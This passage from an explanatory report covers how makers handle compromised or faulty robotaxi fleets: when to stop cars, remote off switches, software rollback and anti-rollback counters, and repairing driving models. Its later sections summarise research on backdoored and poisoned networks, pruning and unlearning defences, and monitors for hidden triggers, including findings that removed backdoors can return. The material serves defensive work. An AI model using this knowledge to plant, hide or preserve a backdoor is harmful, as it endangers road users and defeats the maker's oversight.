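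A company that ordered its whole fleet to stop could easily cause a similar surge. About 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for Waymo's entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut, or about 36 for each worker. If every car stopped and needed three minutes of a worker's time, the last ones would wait nearly two hours. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking each other in pictures from the night of the power cut, so some cars might also have to wait for others to move first.

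The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026 was more sudden. At about 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports that Baidu cars could not move, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026), and videos showed the cars on major roads and elevated highways. Reuters reports that the doors opened but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic, and that local media described people trapped for nearly two hours. Police recorded no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

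China then stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that authorisations had resumed by late July. Baidu's service in Wuhan returned in August, but only in outer districts.

### When to stop and when to let trips finish

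Suppose 50,000 of a company's driverless cars are moving when it discovers a compromise. If one abrupt stop in 10,000 injures someone, stopping all the moving cars immediately causes about 5 injuries. If the trips have half an hour left on average, finishing them takes 25,000 vehicle-hours. Letting the cars finish is therefore safer if the compromise causes fewer than one injury per 5,000 vehicle-hours.

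More generally, let $p$ be the chance that a stop injures someone, $T$ the average time left in a trip and $r$ the number of injuries the compromise causes per vehicle-hour. Stopping at once is safer when

$$r > \frac{p}{T} = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002.$$

The number of cars cancels out, so the rule is the same for a fleet of 500. The result depends heavily on $p$, which nobody knows well. The Wuhan stoppage involved at least 100 cars and no reported injuries, but 100 stops are too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100.

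One injury per 5,000 vehicle-hours is a very high rate. At an average of 25 mph, it equals one injury every 125,000 miles, so a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would injure 16 people a week. The school-bus and flood defects were far below this rate, so letting trips finish was reasonable in both cases. In the hypothetical fleet, a defect this severe would cause about ten injuries an hour, so the company would probably notice it quickly unless reports came in late.

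The company can also tell the cars to pull over at the next safe place. Suppose this takes two minutes and injures someone once in 100,000 stops. The expected number of injuries is then:

| How often the compromise injures someone | Let trips finish | Pull over within two minutes | Stop abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 500,000 vehicle-hours | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Once per 5,000 vehicle-hours | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |
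| Once per 100 vehicle-hours | 250 | 17 | 5 |

With these numbers, pulling over is best for injury rates between about one per 47,000 vehicle-hours and one per 370. An abrupt stop is best only at higher rates, when even two more minutes of driving would be too dangerous.

During an active attack, past injuries no longer predict future ones. Suppose the attacker can make 1% of the moving cars crash at a chosen moment, injuring one person in each, for a total of 500 injuries. Stopping all the cars abruptly would still cause 5, so it is better than letting trips finish if the chance of an attack in that time is more than about 1%. The company might have to act before anyone has been hurt. But if cars under the attacker's control ignore the order to stop, the rest become stationary obstacles in front of them. An attacker might also fake the signs of a compromise to provoke a stop.

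The risk of blocked roads favours letting trips finish. In San Francisco, at least three of the 829 cars in the area hindered emergency services. At that rate, 50,000 stopped cars would do so about 180 times. If one in 20 of those delays harmed someone, the estimated injuries from an abrupt stop would rise from 5 to 14. Stopping abruptly would then be safer than letting trips finish only if the compromise injured people more than once per 1,800 vehicle-hours. This is a rough guess. The rate may be too high for a normal day because that evening was unusually bad, or too low because most of Waymo's cars there were able to drive on, which cars under a stop order would not do.

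None of this applies directly to cars with a supervising driver. The maker should never cut off the steering in these cars mid-bend. The car should warn the driver, give them time to take the wheel, and slow down gently only if they don't respond.

### Erasing the model

Once a car is safely parked, the company can disable the model or erase it. Disabling it keeps the file in place, so engineers can still examine it and the car can return to service quickly, but an attacker who controls the car may be able to switch the model back on. Erasing the model prevents this only if the car also erases its backup copies and the copy in working memory. Erasure also destroys any evidence that engineers have not yet saved.

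Overwriting a large model file on every car takes time. If the file is encrypted, the car can erase just the key, which takes a fraction of a second and leaves the file unreadable. The car should then restart to clear any decrypted copy of the model from memory. The maker can keep its own copy of the key for the investigation.

Erasing the networks also disables any other functions that use them. In a car with a driver, these could include automatic emergency braking, pedestrian detection, and lane-departure and blind-spot warnings. Drivers use these functions even when steering for themselves, so losing them adds risk to every journey. Functions with their own sensors and software keep working. A maker should know which functions share a network before it needs to erase one, and tell drivers which functions they have lost.

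A driverless car may rely on the same networks to detect a pedestrian in front of the bumper or to show remote staff what is around the car. The company should therefore keep them running until the car has parked and its passengers have left. The doors, the hazard lights and the passengers' line to support staff shouldn't depend on the driving model.

Erasing the model too early also leaves many more cars to tow. In San Francisco, people had to retrieve the car after about 4% of the long stops. If 4% of the 50,000 moving cars in the example needed retrieval, 500 crews that each moved one car an hour could clear all 2,000 in four hours. If the company erased the model while all 50,000 were still on the road, the same crews would need more than four days of continuous work.

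### Whether to build in a permanent off switch

A company could give every car a permanent remote off switch for use in a compromise that nobody understands yet. Its main advantage is speed, because whoever has the legal power to order a stop would not have to wait for engineers to find the cause or for new software.

The main objection to a switch that stops the whole fleet is that an attacker could use it too. Someone who stole it could stop every car during the evening rush or an evacuation. In the example above, stopping all 50,000 moving cars would cause about 14 injuries, compared with 500 in the attack the switch is meant to prevent. By those numbers, preventing one such attack would offset about 35 malicious shutdowns. But this assumes the switch still works when an attacker controls the cars, which is when it is most likely to fail. It also leaves out the harm from a shutdown timed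 to coincide with a disaster.

A shutdown switch can also be triggered by accident. An industry insider quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) thought a safety self-check had probably stopped the cars in Wuhan. FintecDaily itself called it a large cloud failure, and Baidu had not published the cause by September. If the insider was right, a protective measure left passengers stranded on elevated highways. The risk of an accidental stop is greatest when each car needs regular permission from a central server to keep driving. An attacker can't keep such a car running by blocking a stop order, but any long server failure stops the fleet. Letting cars finish their trips after losing contact would reduce the danger but would also give an attacker more time.

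Anyone who can install software on every car can stop them all, even if the fleet has no off switch. A separate switch is worth having if it can do less than an update and uses different keys and servers. It should be able to make cars refuse new trips and pull over, but not brake hard or erase anything. Each region should have its own key, and two people should have to approve each use. A thief with one key could then cause a bad traffic jam in one region, but could not leave the whole fleet stopped in traffic lanes. Erasing the model should require a second command that a car accepts only when it is parked and empty.

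## Rolling back to an earlier version

Rolling back is usually the fastest way to restore a fleet's full service, because the earlier version already exists and has run on public roads. Engineers can start once they have checked that it lacks the fault and still works with the cars, even if they don't yet know why the later version fails.

### What a car needs in order to go back

The car needs a stored copy of the earlier version or a way to download one. Many vehicle computers have two partitions, separate areas of storage that can each hold a complete version of the software. The computer runs from one partition while it writes an update to the other, then restarts from the new version. The old version remains on the first partition, so going back takes only another restart.

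United Nations rules on vehicle software updates have a similar requirement. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, says vehicles must be able to restore the previous version after a failed update. The glossary entry *unece r156*, from the software vendor itemis, describes the requirement more loosely as reaching a safe state. Neither version helps much with a faulty driving model, because the model can install correctly, start normally and then drive past a stopped school bus three weeks later.

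By the time the maker discovers a fault, the version on the second partition may have it too. Suppose release 40 introduces a fault and the maker discovers it after release 42. Each update has overwritten the older of the two stored versions, so the cars hold releases 41 and 42, which both have the fault. The cars have to download release 39, so the maker must have kept a clean copy. The *best practices* for Uptane, a framework that secures vehicle updates, advise makers to store every software file and its hash on a separate offline system. The maker can then recover the original even if an attacker has altered the files on the update server.

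The car's other software and data must also be compatible with the restored release. Release 39 may expect an older map format or older firmware, the low-level software in parts such as cameras and brake controllers. Uptane advises makers to record which files depend on each other and which conflict, so that they can send a complete set that works together. The car should keep its current calibration measurements, converted to the old format if necessary, because a workshop may have replaced a camera since release 39 and the old calibration file would be wrong for the new camera.

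The last known good version is free of the compromise under investigation, but it may have other defects. Rolling back to release 39 also removes the improvements made in releases 40 to 42. If release 41 taught the model to stop for floodwater, the cars will lose that ability, and the maker may have to add a weather restriction at the same time. If the compromise is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, engineers have no recording of the failure to test release 39 on, so they must rely on the training record to show that release 39 was not trained on the suspect data.

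### Tesla's false braking in October 2021

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives an almost hour-by-hour account of a rollback. Tesla rolled back the software because of a defect, not an attack, and every car had a driver. The company had planned to release version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta, a driver-assistance package it was testing with selected owners, on Friday 22 October. Teixeira and Jin (2021) report that on Saturday Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said internal testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights. Tesla sent the release to owners late that night.

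On Sunday morning owners began to report that their cars were giving collision warnings when nothing was in the way and braking for no reason. Within hours Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it disabled forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, rolled the software back to "the nearest available version", or both. The filing doesn't include the number of cars that received each treatment.

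SlashGear's *Tesla Pulled The Latest FSD Beta From Owners' Cars Today* reports that Musk announced a temporary return to version 10.2, which dated from 11 October. However, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla rolls back FSD Beta V10.3 after early issues discovered by testers* reports that Tesla sent out its regular production software. That may explain why some owners told Teixeira and Jin that they had lost the beta entirely, since the nearest available version for their cars may not have included it.

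By Sunday evening, Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault every time, had found its cause and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and could no longer trigger the false braking. On Monday morning, 25 October, Tesla began sending out the corrected release and turned the warning and braking functions back on in cars that had installed it. It decided on a recall the next day.

Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes or injuries. In its first filing, on 29 October, Tesla stated that all but 17 of 11,704 cars had the corrected release or a later one. The final count was 11,728 cars, all of which had such a release by 12 November.

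The fault began when a car woke from Sentry Mode, which monitors the surroundings of a parked car, or from Summon Standby Mode. In both modes, one of two onboard chips sleeps to save power. After waking, the chips could lose communication, and the neural networks that process video on one of them ran less consistently than they should. The networks could then report negative speeds for other vehicles, presumably as if those vehicles were approaching, which could trigger the warnings and the brakes. The fix repaired the communication between the chips. Retraining the networks would have been the wrong fix, even though they produced the false readings.

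Ordinary tests could easily miss this fault. Replaying recorded drives on a computer that is always awake would never trigger it, nor would a test drive in a car that had not been asleep. Musk said that internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in every condition. The fault was also fairly rare, at about one report per 300 cars. If test drivers had noticed it at the same rate, a test fleet of 50 cars would have had only about a 15% chance of producing at least one report. But once the engineers knew about the fault, they reproduced it within a day, so a routine test that woke the car from each low-power mode and then drove it in traffic might well have caught it.

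The interim measure left cars without emergency braking until drivers installed the correction, at least a day later for cars disabled on Sunday morning. False braking can cause a rear-end crash, but a car without emergency braking may hit something in front that it would otherwise have avoided. Going back to version 10.2 should have avoided this trade-off, because the communication fault first appeared in the later release.

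Rollback gained Tesla only about a day here because its engineers found the cause quickly and could fix it in conventional code. It gains far more time when the patch takes weeks, as with Waymo's freeway construction zones.

### Why cars refuse old software

An attacker who knows of a security hole in release 38 can use it against a car running release 42 by making the car reinstall release 38. The maker signed that release, so a signature check alone won't stop the attack. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the security chips in cars, lists three defences: version counters in tamper-resistant memory, anti-rollback fuses, and version numbers inside the signed data. An anti-rollback fuse is a one-way switch in a chip, so a counter made of fuses can only go up.

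These defences can also block a rollback that the maker wants. Espressif's *Rollback and Anti-Rollback*, a manual for chips used in many kinds of device, describes a start-up program that returns to the previous version after a serious error. The same program will not start any version whose security number is lower than the number stored in the chip's fuses. Once a new release has raised the stored number, the copy in the second partition may no longer start.

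A maker can wait to block rollback until the new version is known to work. In *system-updates-and-rollback*, part of the documentation for the Apertis operating system, Aina recommends allowing rollback only after an upgrade and before the device has confirmed that the new version works. This suits software whose faults show up at startup. But a rare fault in a driving model may take weeks on the road to appear, and allowing rollback for that long would leave the old security holes open.

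Reissuing the old content under a higher version number, with a new signature, is usually better. In the example above, the maker would publish a release 43 that contains the driving model from release 39, and the car would accept it as an upgrade. Engineers can check that the model file's hash matches that of the stored original, to confirm that only the packaging has changed.

A car that follows the Uptane framework keeps a signed list of available files and rejects any list older than the last one it received. It also rejects a file whose release counter is lower than that of the file it would replace, but accepts one with an equal counter. Never raising the counters would make rollback easy, but an attacker who took over the server that assigns updates to cars could then install any old version. Uptane advises against this and recommends raising the counter whenever cars must not go back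 past a release, for instance because that release fixed a known vulnerability. To roll back anyway, the maker lists the old file under a raised counter and signs the new list with keys kept offline. This is slower, so a maker that wants to roll back within hours should rehearse it and know who can reach the keys outside working hours.

Suppose releases 39 and 40 have counter 5, and releases 41 and 42, which include a fix for a hole in the car's mobile connection, have counter 6. A car on release 40 will accept release 39 as it is. A car on release 42 will refuse it until the maker signs a new entry that gives release 39 counter 6, and installing it would reopen the hole. If the driving model and the connection software are separate files, the maker can avoid this by combining the model from release 39 with the connection software from release 42. Nobody has driven with that combination,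 so it needs its own tests. The eventual patch should have counter 7 so that an attacker who later takes over the server can't send patched cars back to an older model.

Counters can also run out. Nordic Semiconductor's *Downgrade protection* explains that, on the company's chips, the storage set aside for the counter limits how many times it can go up. *Automotive HSMs* puts vehicle lifetimes at more than 10 to 15 years. A maker that raised the counter with each monthly release would need 180 steps in 15 years, which is another reason to raise it only when security requires it.

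### When the earlier version is no better

Rollback can't remove a backdoor if the poisoned data that created it is older than every stored version. Makers tend to reuse training data from one release to the next, so a clip an attacker altered two years ago may have shaped every model since. Rolling back would then replace one backdoored model with another, so the maker has to retrain on clean data instead.

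An old model may also have become less suitable while in storage. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that returning to an earlier model restores its parameters, but that its competence depends on an environment that may have changed since. A city may have rebuilt a junction or changed its traffic signs. The longer the gap between versions, the more the maker has to retest before it can call the old one good.

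That gap can differ between cars in the same fleet. Tesla's cars with its older Hardware 3 computer had stayed on version 12.6 of Full Self-Driving since early 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket*, while cars with newer computers moved on to version 14. In June 2026 Tesla began to give the older cars V14 Lite, a compressed model that imitates the newer one. If Tesla had needed to roll back that first release, the older cars would have returned to software more than a year old, while the newer cars might have had a much more recent version to return to. Cars built after the last known good version was released may have no earlier version that supports their sensors.

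A rollback also can't undo physical damage. In *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers To Overheat*, Stumpf writes that some owners of Hardware 3 cars reported in August 2026 that their computers had overheated or failed after the V14 Lite update. These reports are anecdotal, and nobody has confirmed that the update caused the problems. If it did, going back to the older software might stop the overheating, but a failed computer would still need replacing.

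### Catching a bad version before or after release

A maker that can roll back quickly may be tempted to release new versions with less testing. Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated two-armed robot that had to put a peg into a hole. The robot used four learned modules, which the researchers retrained over 13 rounds. In three of the rounds, they replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to the modules' parameters. They repeated this in four runs with different random seeds, for a total of 12 damaged versions.

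One group of runs accepted every new version. In a second group, a gate tested the new and current versions on 30 fresh attempts each, and accepted the new one only if its average reward, a score for how well the robot did the task, was no more than 10% below the current version's. The third group accepted every version but restored the previous one if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

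| | No check | Gate before release | Rollback after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged versions caught | None | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Average drop in reward in the round with the damaged version | 14.5% | No drop | 17.6% |
| Undamaged versions refused or reversed | None | 22.5% | None |

The gate's perfect score means little, because the researchers chose noise that would do enough damage to exceed the gate's threshold. The damaged versions earned 16% to 36% less reward. The rate at which the gate refused undamaged versions is more informative. It was zero in two of the runs, but 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of the refused versions may really have been worse, since training can cause a regression without added noise. For a fleet waiting for a patch, each refusal would mean more time under restriction.

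All three of the rollback system's misses came in the same run, where performance fell by 6% to 13.4%, just short of the threshold for a rollback. In a separate test with varying amounts of noise, the system caught 11 of 12 versions at the original level and 5 of 12 at 70% of that level. It caught none at 40% or less because the damage stayed within the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more but would probably also roll back some sound versions.

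Qin and colleagues conclude that rollback should supplement a gate rather than replace it, since rollback can happen only after the bad version is in use. A bad version lowered the robot's score for a round, but in a fleet it could cause crashes.

The experiment covered one simulated task, and its faults were artificial. Random noise makes a model worse at almost everything, whereas a real regression may affect a single situation. If a fault ruined only one trip in 10,000, average performance would fall by 0.01%, far too little for either threshold to detect. A maker needs tests and alarms for specific dangerous events, such as passing a stopped school bus, as well as for average performance.

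Rollback can also fail after the alarm has worked. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), another simulated robot study, reports that rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where a new version's behaviour drifted after activation. That figure is weak evidence about cars, but a maker should be ready to restrict the cars or stop them safely in case the old version does not restore safe driving.

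## Repairing a learned driving model

When every stored version has the fault or is too dangerous to restore, the maker has to repair the model itself. Each weight affects the car's behaviour in many situations, so a change that corrects its behaviour in one situation can alter it in others.

For example, suppose a toy model decides whether to stop for a vehicle by adding up three weights, one each for yellow paint, flashing lights and an extended stop arm. A school bus has all three features but scores too low, so the car drives past. Training adds 0.2 to each weight, which raises the bus's score by 0.6. It also raises the score of a yellow roadworks truck with flashing lights and no stop arm by 0.4, so the car may wait behind the truck indefinitely.

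In general, if the score for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$ and training corrects the input $x_1$ by adding $c\,x_1$ to the weights, the score of any other input $x_2$ changes by

$$c\,(x_1 \cdot x_2),$$

which is zero only if the two inputs don't overlap. In the toy model, an engineer could avoid the problem by raising only the stop-arm weight. In a real driving model, few weights correspond to anything a person could name.

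### Counting what a repair breaks

The negative flip rate is the share of test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a maker tests its model on 10,000 scenarios and the old version fails 200. A patch fixes 120 of these failures but causes 70 new ones, so total failures fall from 200 to 150. The negative flip rate is 70 out of 10,000, or 0.7%. Some papers, such as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), divide only by the cases the old model got right, which would give 70 out of 9,800, or 0.71%.

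Failures have fallen by a quarter, but the patch may still make the fleet more dangerous. The maker knew about the 200 old failures and may have kept its cars away from the places where they occur. The 70 new ones are in situations where it lets the cars drive freely. Scenarios also differ in how often they come up and how much harm a failure would do, so the maker should weight each one by both before comparing the totals.

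An overall score can hide many individual gains and losses. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested a video model on 506 pairs of clips, each with one physically possible clip and one impossible one, under four settings. They changed how the test software scored the model without changing the model's weights. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, but the model passed 114 tests under fewer settings than before and 100 under more.

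### Five ways to repair the model

The times below are rough estimates for a large driving model and leave out testing.

| Method | Time | Data needed | What it can guarantee | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from clean data | Days to weeks | The full training set without the suspect part | The removed data had no influence on the new weights | New mistakes anywhere; poison that nobody found |
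| Fine-tune on failure cases | Hours to days | Many varied examples of the failure, plus ordinary driving | Nothing beyond the cases tested | The model forgets other skills, or learns only the examples |
| Edit or prune selected weights | Minutes to days | A small set of failures and successes | A proven correction for certain inputs, on small networks | Repairs very little, or damages ordinary driving |
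| Unlearning | Hours to days | A small clean dataset, ideally with examples of the trigger | Usually nothing | Leaves traces that later training can revive |
| Add a rule or monitor | Hours to days | A few recordings and a reliable signal | The right action whenever the signal is right | False activations and conflicts with other behaviour |

### Retraining and fine-tuning

To retrain, engineers use the training record to remove the suspect data, then train again from fresh weights or a base model they trust. They compress the result for the car's computer. If the car's model learned by imitating a larger teacher model, as Waymo's models do, they have to retrain the teacher first. A student model that learns from clean examples usually doesn't pick up its teacher's backdoor, but *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind that still worked more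 than 96% of the time after such training.

Retraining is the surest way to remove the influence of bad data, but it also changes behaviour that was sound. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the test images (the negative flip rate) without improving overall accuracy.

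Fine-tuning continues training from the current weights, so it is faster than retraining from scratch and usually changes the model less. Engineers collect recordings of the failure, make variations of them in a simulator, and mix them with ordinary driving, which the model may otherwise get worse at. If the examples vary too little, the model may learn to stop for the bus in the recording but not for other buses. Engineers should therefore keep some failures out of the training set and test the model on them afterward.

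*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image-recognition tasks. Methods that retrained or fine-tuned the whole network corrected 14.8% of its mistakes on average, compared with 7.3% for methods that changed selected neurons and 6.0% for those that changed selected layers. Whole-network methods also had the highest average negative flip rate, which measures how often a repaired model gets wrong what the original got right. Their rate was 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for neuron-level methods and 0.9% for layer-level methods. More aggressive methods tended to correct more mistakes but also introduce more new ones. One method corrected about 36% of the mistakes but had a negative flip rate of about 12%.

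Only 11 of the 63 combinations of method and task corrected more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering overall accuracy. Results also got worse as networks grew. One method corrected over 70% of the mistakes made by an 8-layer network for reading digits, but under 3% on a 69-layer network. On a 249-layer network, it cut accuracy by more than 10%. The whole-network methods that worked on the largest network took 12 to 35 hours on a machine with two graphics cards. None of these networks drove a car, and a driving model is larger than any of them, so a maker shouldn't expect a general repair method to work on the first attempt.

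### Training the new model to keep old successes

Yan and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce negative flips, which they call positive-congruent training. The new model learns its task as usual, but it pays an extra penalty for departing from the old model's output, and the penalty is larger on examples that the old model got right. The quantity that training minimises is

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \big[\alpha + \beta\, r_i\big]\, D_i,$$

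where $D_i$ is the difference between the two models' outputs on example $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the old model was right on it and 0 if it was wrong. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the penalty for all examples and the addition for the old model's successes, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalties count against the task itself. Copying the old model everywhere would preserve its mistakes as well.

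On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Emphasizing the images that the old model had classified correctly during training cut the flip rate only to 5.72%. Averaging the answers of many networks cut it furthest, to 1.70%, but needed about 15 times as many weights, which would be hard to run on a car's computer.

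Later work has reduced negative flips in harder cases without eliminating them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) updated a network that recognized half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories to recognize all of them. Ordinary retraining had a negative flip rate of 9.15%. The method of Yan and colleagues lowered this to 7.55%, and *ELODI* (2022), which trains one network to imitate a group of networks, lowered it to 7.61%. Ricci and colleagues reduced the rate to 6.09% with almost no change in overall error. During training, they give the new categories a bonus that they later remove, which forces the network to separate the old categories more clearly. The network also learns from both the old model and a freshly trained one.

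*ELODI* also points out that negative flips include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence, so a maker can't catch them all by looking for cases where the model is unsure.

Another option is to combine the two models after training. According to *RAGFlip* (2026), Schumann et al. (2024) blended the old and new weights, which reduced negative flips and kept some of the improvement. You et al. let the original and repaired models vote, which also reduced side effects. To use voting, a car would need enough computing power to run both models at once. It would also have to choose one model's whole path, because averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right produces a path straight into it.

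All of these results come from classifiers, where an answer is either right or wrong. A driving model can handle a junction safely in many ways, so its maker first has to define what counts as a pass in each scenario, such as stopping for the bus without braking hard enough to cause a rear-end crash. After tampering, the reference model should be a version from before the attack, since the penalty might otherwise help preserve a backdoor. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that an updated model can also be easier to attack in situations where the old model resisted, so engineers need to count those cases separately.

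### Editing and pruning weights

Editing is meant to confine the repair to a few weights. Engineers run the model on cases it gets wrong and cases it gets right, pick out the weights that strongly affect the failures but not the successes, and search for better values for those weights alone.

In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues tried regression-free repair at Fujitsu on a network that sorts images of cars into seven classes. They tested 66 combinations of settings, running each ten times. Some combinations caused no regressions in the class being repaired, but when the researchers required no regressions on either the training or the test data, the repairs typically fixed one image or none. They conclude that regressions on unseen data are inherently difficult to suppress, because engineers can only repair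 a model using data they already have.

With some methods that edit a single layer, engineers can prove mathematically that a correction holds for certain inputs. You and colleagues tested two of these methods. Both took under five minutes on the networks they could handle, but neither worked on the largest network. Such a proof would also cover only the inputs the engineers had specified, which might not include a new camera image of the same school bus.

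Pruning switches off selected neurons. Engineers mainly use it against backdoors, in the hope that some neurons respond to the trigger and do little else. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports a test of this on a network that finds lane markings. The researchers pruned neurons in its final convolutional layer, which has 512. Switching off 50 barely affected the backdoor. Switching off 400 cut the attack's success from 74.2% to 15.9%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74.2% to 21.2%, too low for use on the road.

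### How well backdoor removal works

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without fully retraining it. If engineers have examples of the backdoor's trigger, they can train the model to respond to them correctly. If they don't, they can search for small image changes that push the model towards a wrong answer, then train it to answer correctly despite them. This second method removes the backdoor only if the changes resemble the real trigger.

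*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoor removal methods against ten attacks on a small image classifier. Each method could use 5% of the clean training data. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the repaired models on data that contained a few poisoned examples, to see whether the backdoor returned.

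| Removal method | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success after removal | Attack success after brief retraining with some poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| Reconstruct the trigger, then unlearn it (BTI-DBF) | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Prune suspicious neurons (ANP) | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| Unlearn image changes found by search (SAU) | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| The researchers' own unlearning method (BI-BAU) | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
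| Fine-tune on real examples of the trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The pruning method cut one attack's success rate to 0.6% and left another's at 97.5%. An investigator who doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model has can't predict how well pruning will work. Having real examples of the trigger made the most difference, which is a strong reason to save every recording of a suspected attack.

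Removed backdoors can therefore return. After the brief retraining, the attack again worked more than half the time on models repaired with the first three methods in the table, while models that had never had a backdoor largely resisted the same retraining. The retraining data contained poisoned examples, so this doesn't show that a backdoor comes back during ordinary training on clean data. But if a maker removes a backdoor and keeps training on clips from the same compromised supplier, a few bad clips could bring it back. The maker needs to clean its data before the next release, even if the repaired model passes its tests.

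Fine-tuning on clean data alone is the simplest removal method, but it often fails on models closer to those used for driving. Fifty passes through clean data cut the lane-marking attack's success from 74.2% to 63.7%. In a robot model that turns images and instructions into movements, clean fine-tuning lowered an attack's success from 86.4% to 73.4%, but it also lowered the robot's success at normal tasks from 95.2% to 90.2%, according to *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026).

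*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports similar results for models that describe images or answer questions about them. Clean fine-tuning left five of six attacks working more than 83% of the time on one model. On another, it cut an attack's success to 0.2% but reduced the model's ordinary score from 83.6 to 8.7. The researchers' method, which removes selected patterns of change from the weights, worked in every setting they tested with only 64 clean samples.

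Training on paired examples gave better results on robots. In *TMT* (2026), researchers ran the same task with and without the trigger, then trained the model to act in both cases as it had when the trigger was absent. The robot then completed 92.2% to 95.5% of its tasks with the trigger present, and its success rate without the trigger changed by at most 2.2%. A maker could use this method only after investigators had identified the trigger.

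Removal methods can lower accuracy even when there is nothing to remove. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied eight methods to image classifiers that were essentially free of poison. Seven of them lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the models. More clean data helped. One method that combines pruning and fine-tuning reduced accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. A carmaker has far more recordings than most defenders, but after a poisoning attack it may not know which recordings to trust.

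Removing a backdoor from a fleet's driving model is at best a temporary measure while the maker retrains from clean data. It might justify returning some restricted cars to service sooner if investigators know the trigger and can test for it. If they don't know the trigger, a low attack success rate after removing other backdoors is little reassurance.

### Adding a rule or a monitor

The maker can also leave the model alone and add code that overrides it. Engineers choose a condition and an action, and put the code between the model and the controls. A rule for school buses might keep the car still whenever its sensors detect a stopped bus ahead with its lights flashing.

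The logic of such a rule is easy to check. A rule with five yes-or-no conditions has only 32 combinations, and engineers can test them all. But these tests show only that the car will stop if the system detects the bus. If the rule relies on the compromised model's detections, a fault that makes the model miss the bus will also keep the rule from triggering. The rule should use a separate network or sensor where possible.

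The rule can also stop a car when there is no bus. Suppose it checks for a bus ten times a second and makes a false detection once in a million checks. A fleet that drives two million miles a week at an average of 25 mph spends 80,000 hours on the road, so the rule would cause about 2,900 false stops a week. Requiring five detections in a row would prevent many of these stops but delay braking by almost half a second.

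If engineers don't know what triggers a backdoor, they can't write a rule that checks for the trigger. They can instead add a monitor that learns what the model's internal activity looks like in normal operation and reacts when that activity changes. In simulation, the monitor in *TMT* caught 73.6% to 100% of robot runs with a trigger, depending on the attack, and raised false alarms in up to 8.57% of normal runs. At the highest rate, a robotaxi would interrupt about one in 12 normal trips.

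Another possibility is to clean the camera images before they reach the model, but speed is a problem. *ODPure* (2026) does this for object detectors and takes about 15 seconds per image, during which a car at 25 mph travels 550 feet. For now, that limits the method to checking recorded images.

Even a correct rule can cause trouble when it interacts with the rest of the system. One rule may hold a car behind a school bus while another requires it to clear the way for an ambulance behind it. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and engineers have to decide which rule takes priority in every pair that can conflict. Waymo's school-bus regression involved such a conflict, between stopping for the bus and keeping out of the way. The model may also behave badly when a rule overrides it. It might keep planning a path around the bus and follow it as soon as the rule stops applying, from a position that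 was rare in its training data.

### Choosing between an override and a retrained model

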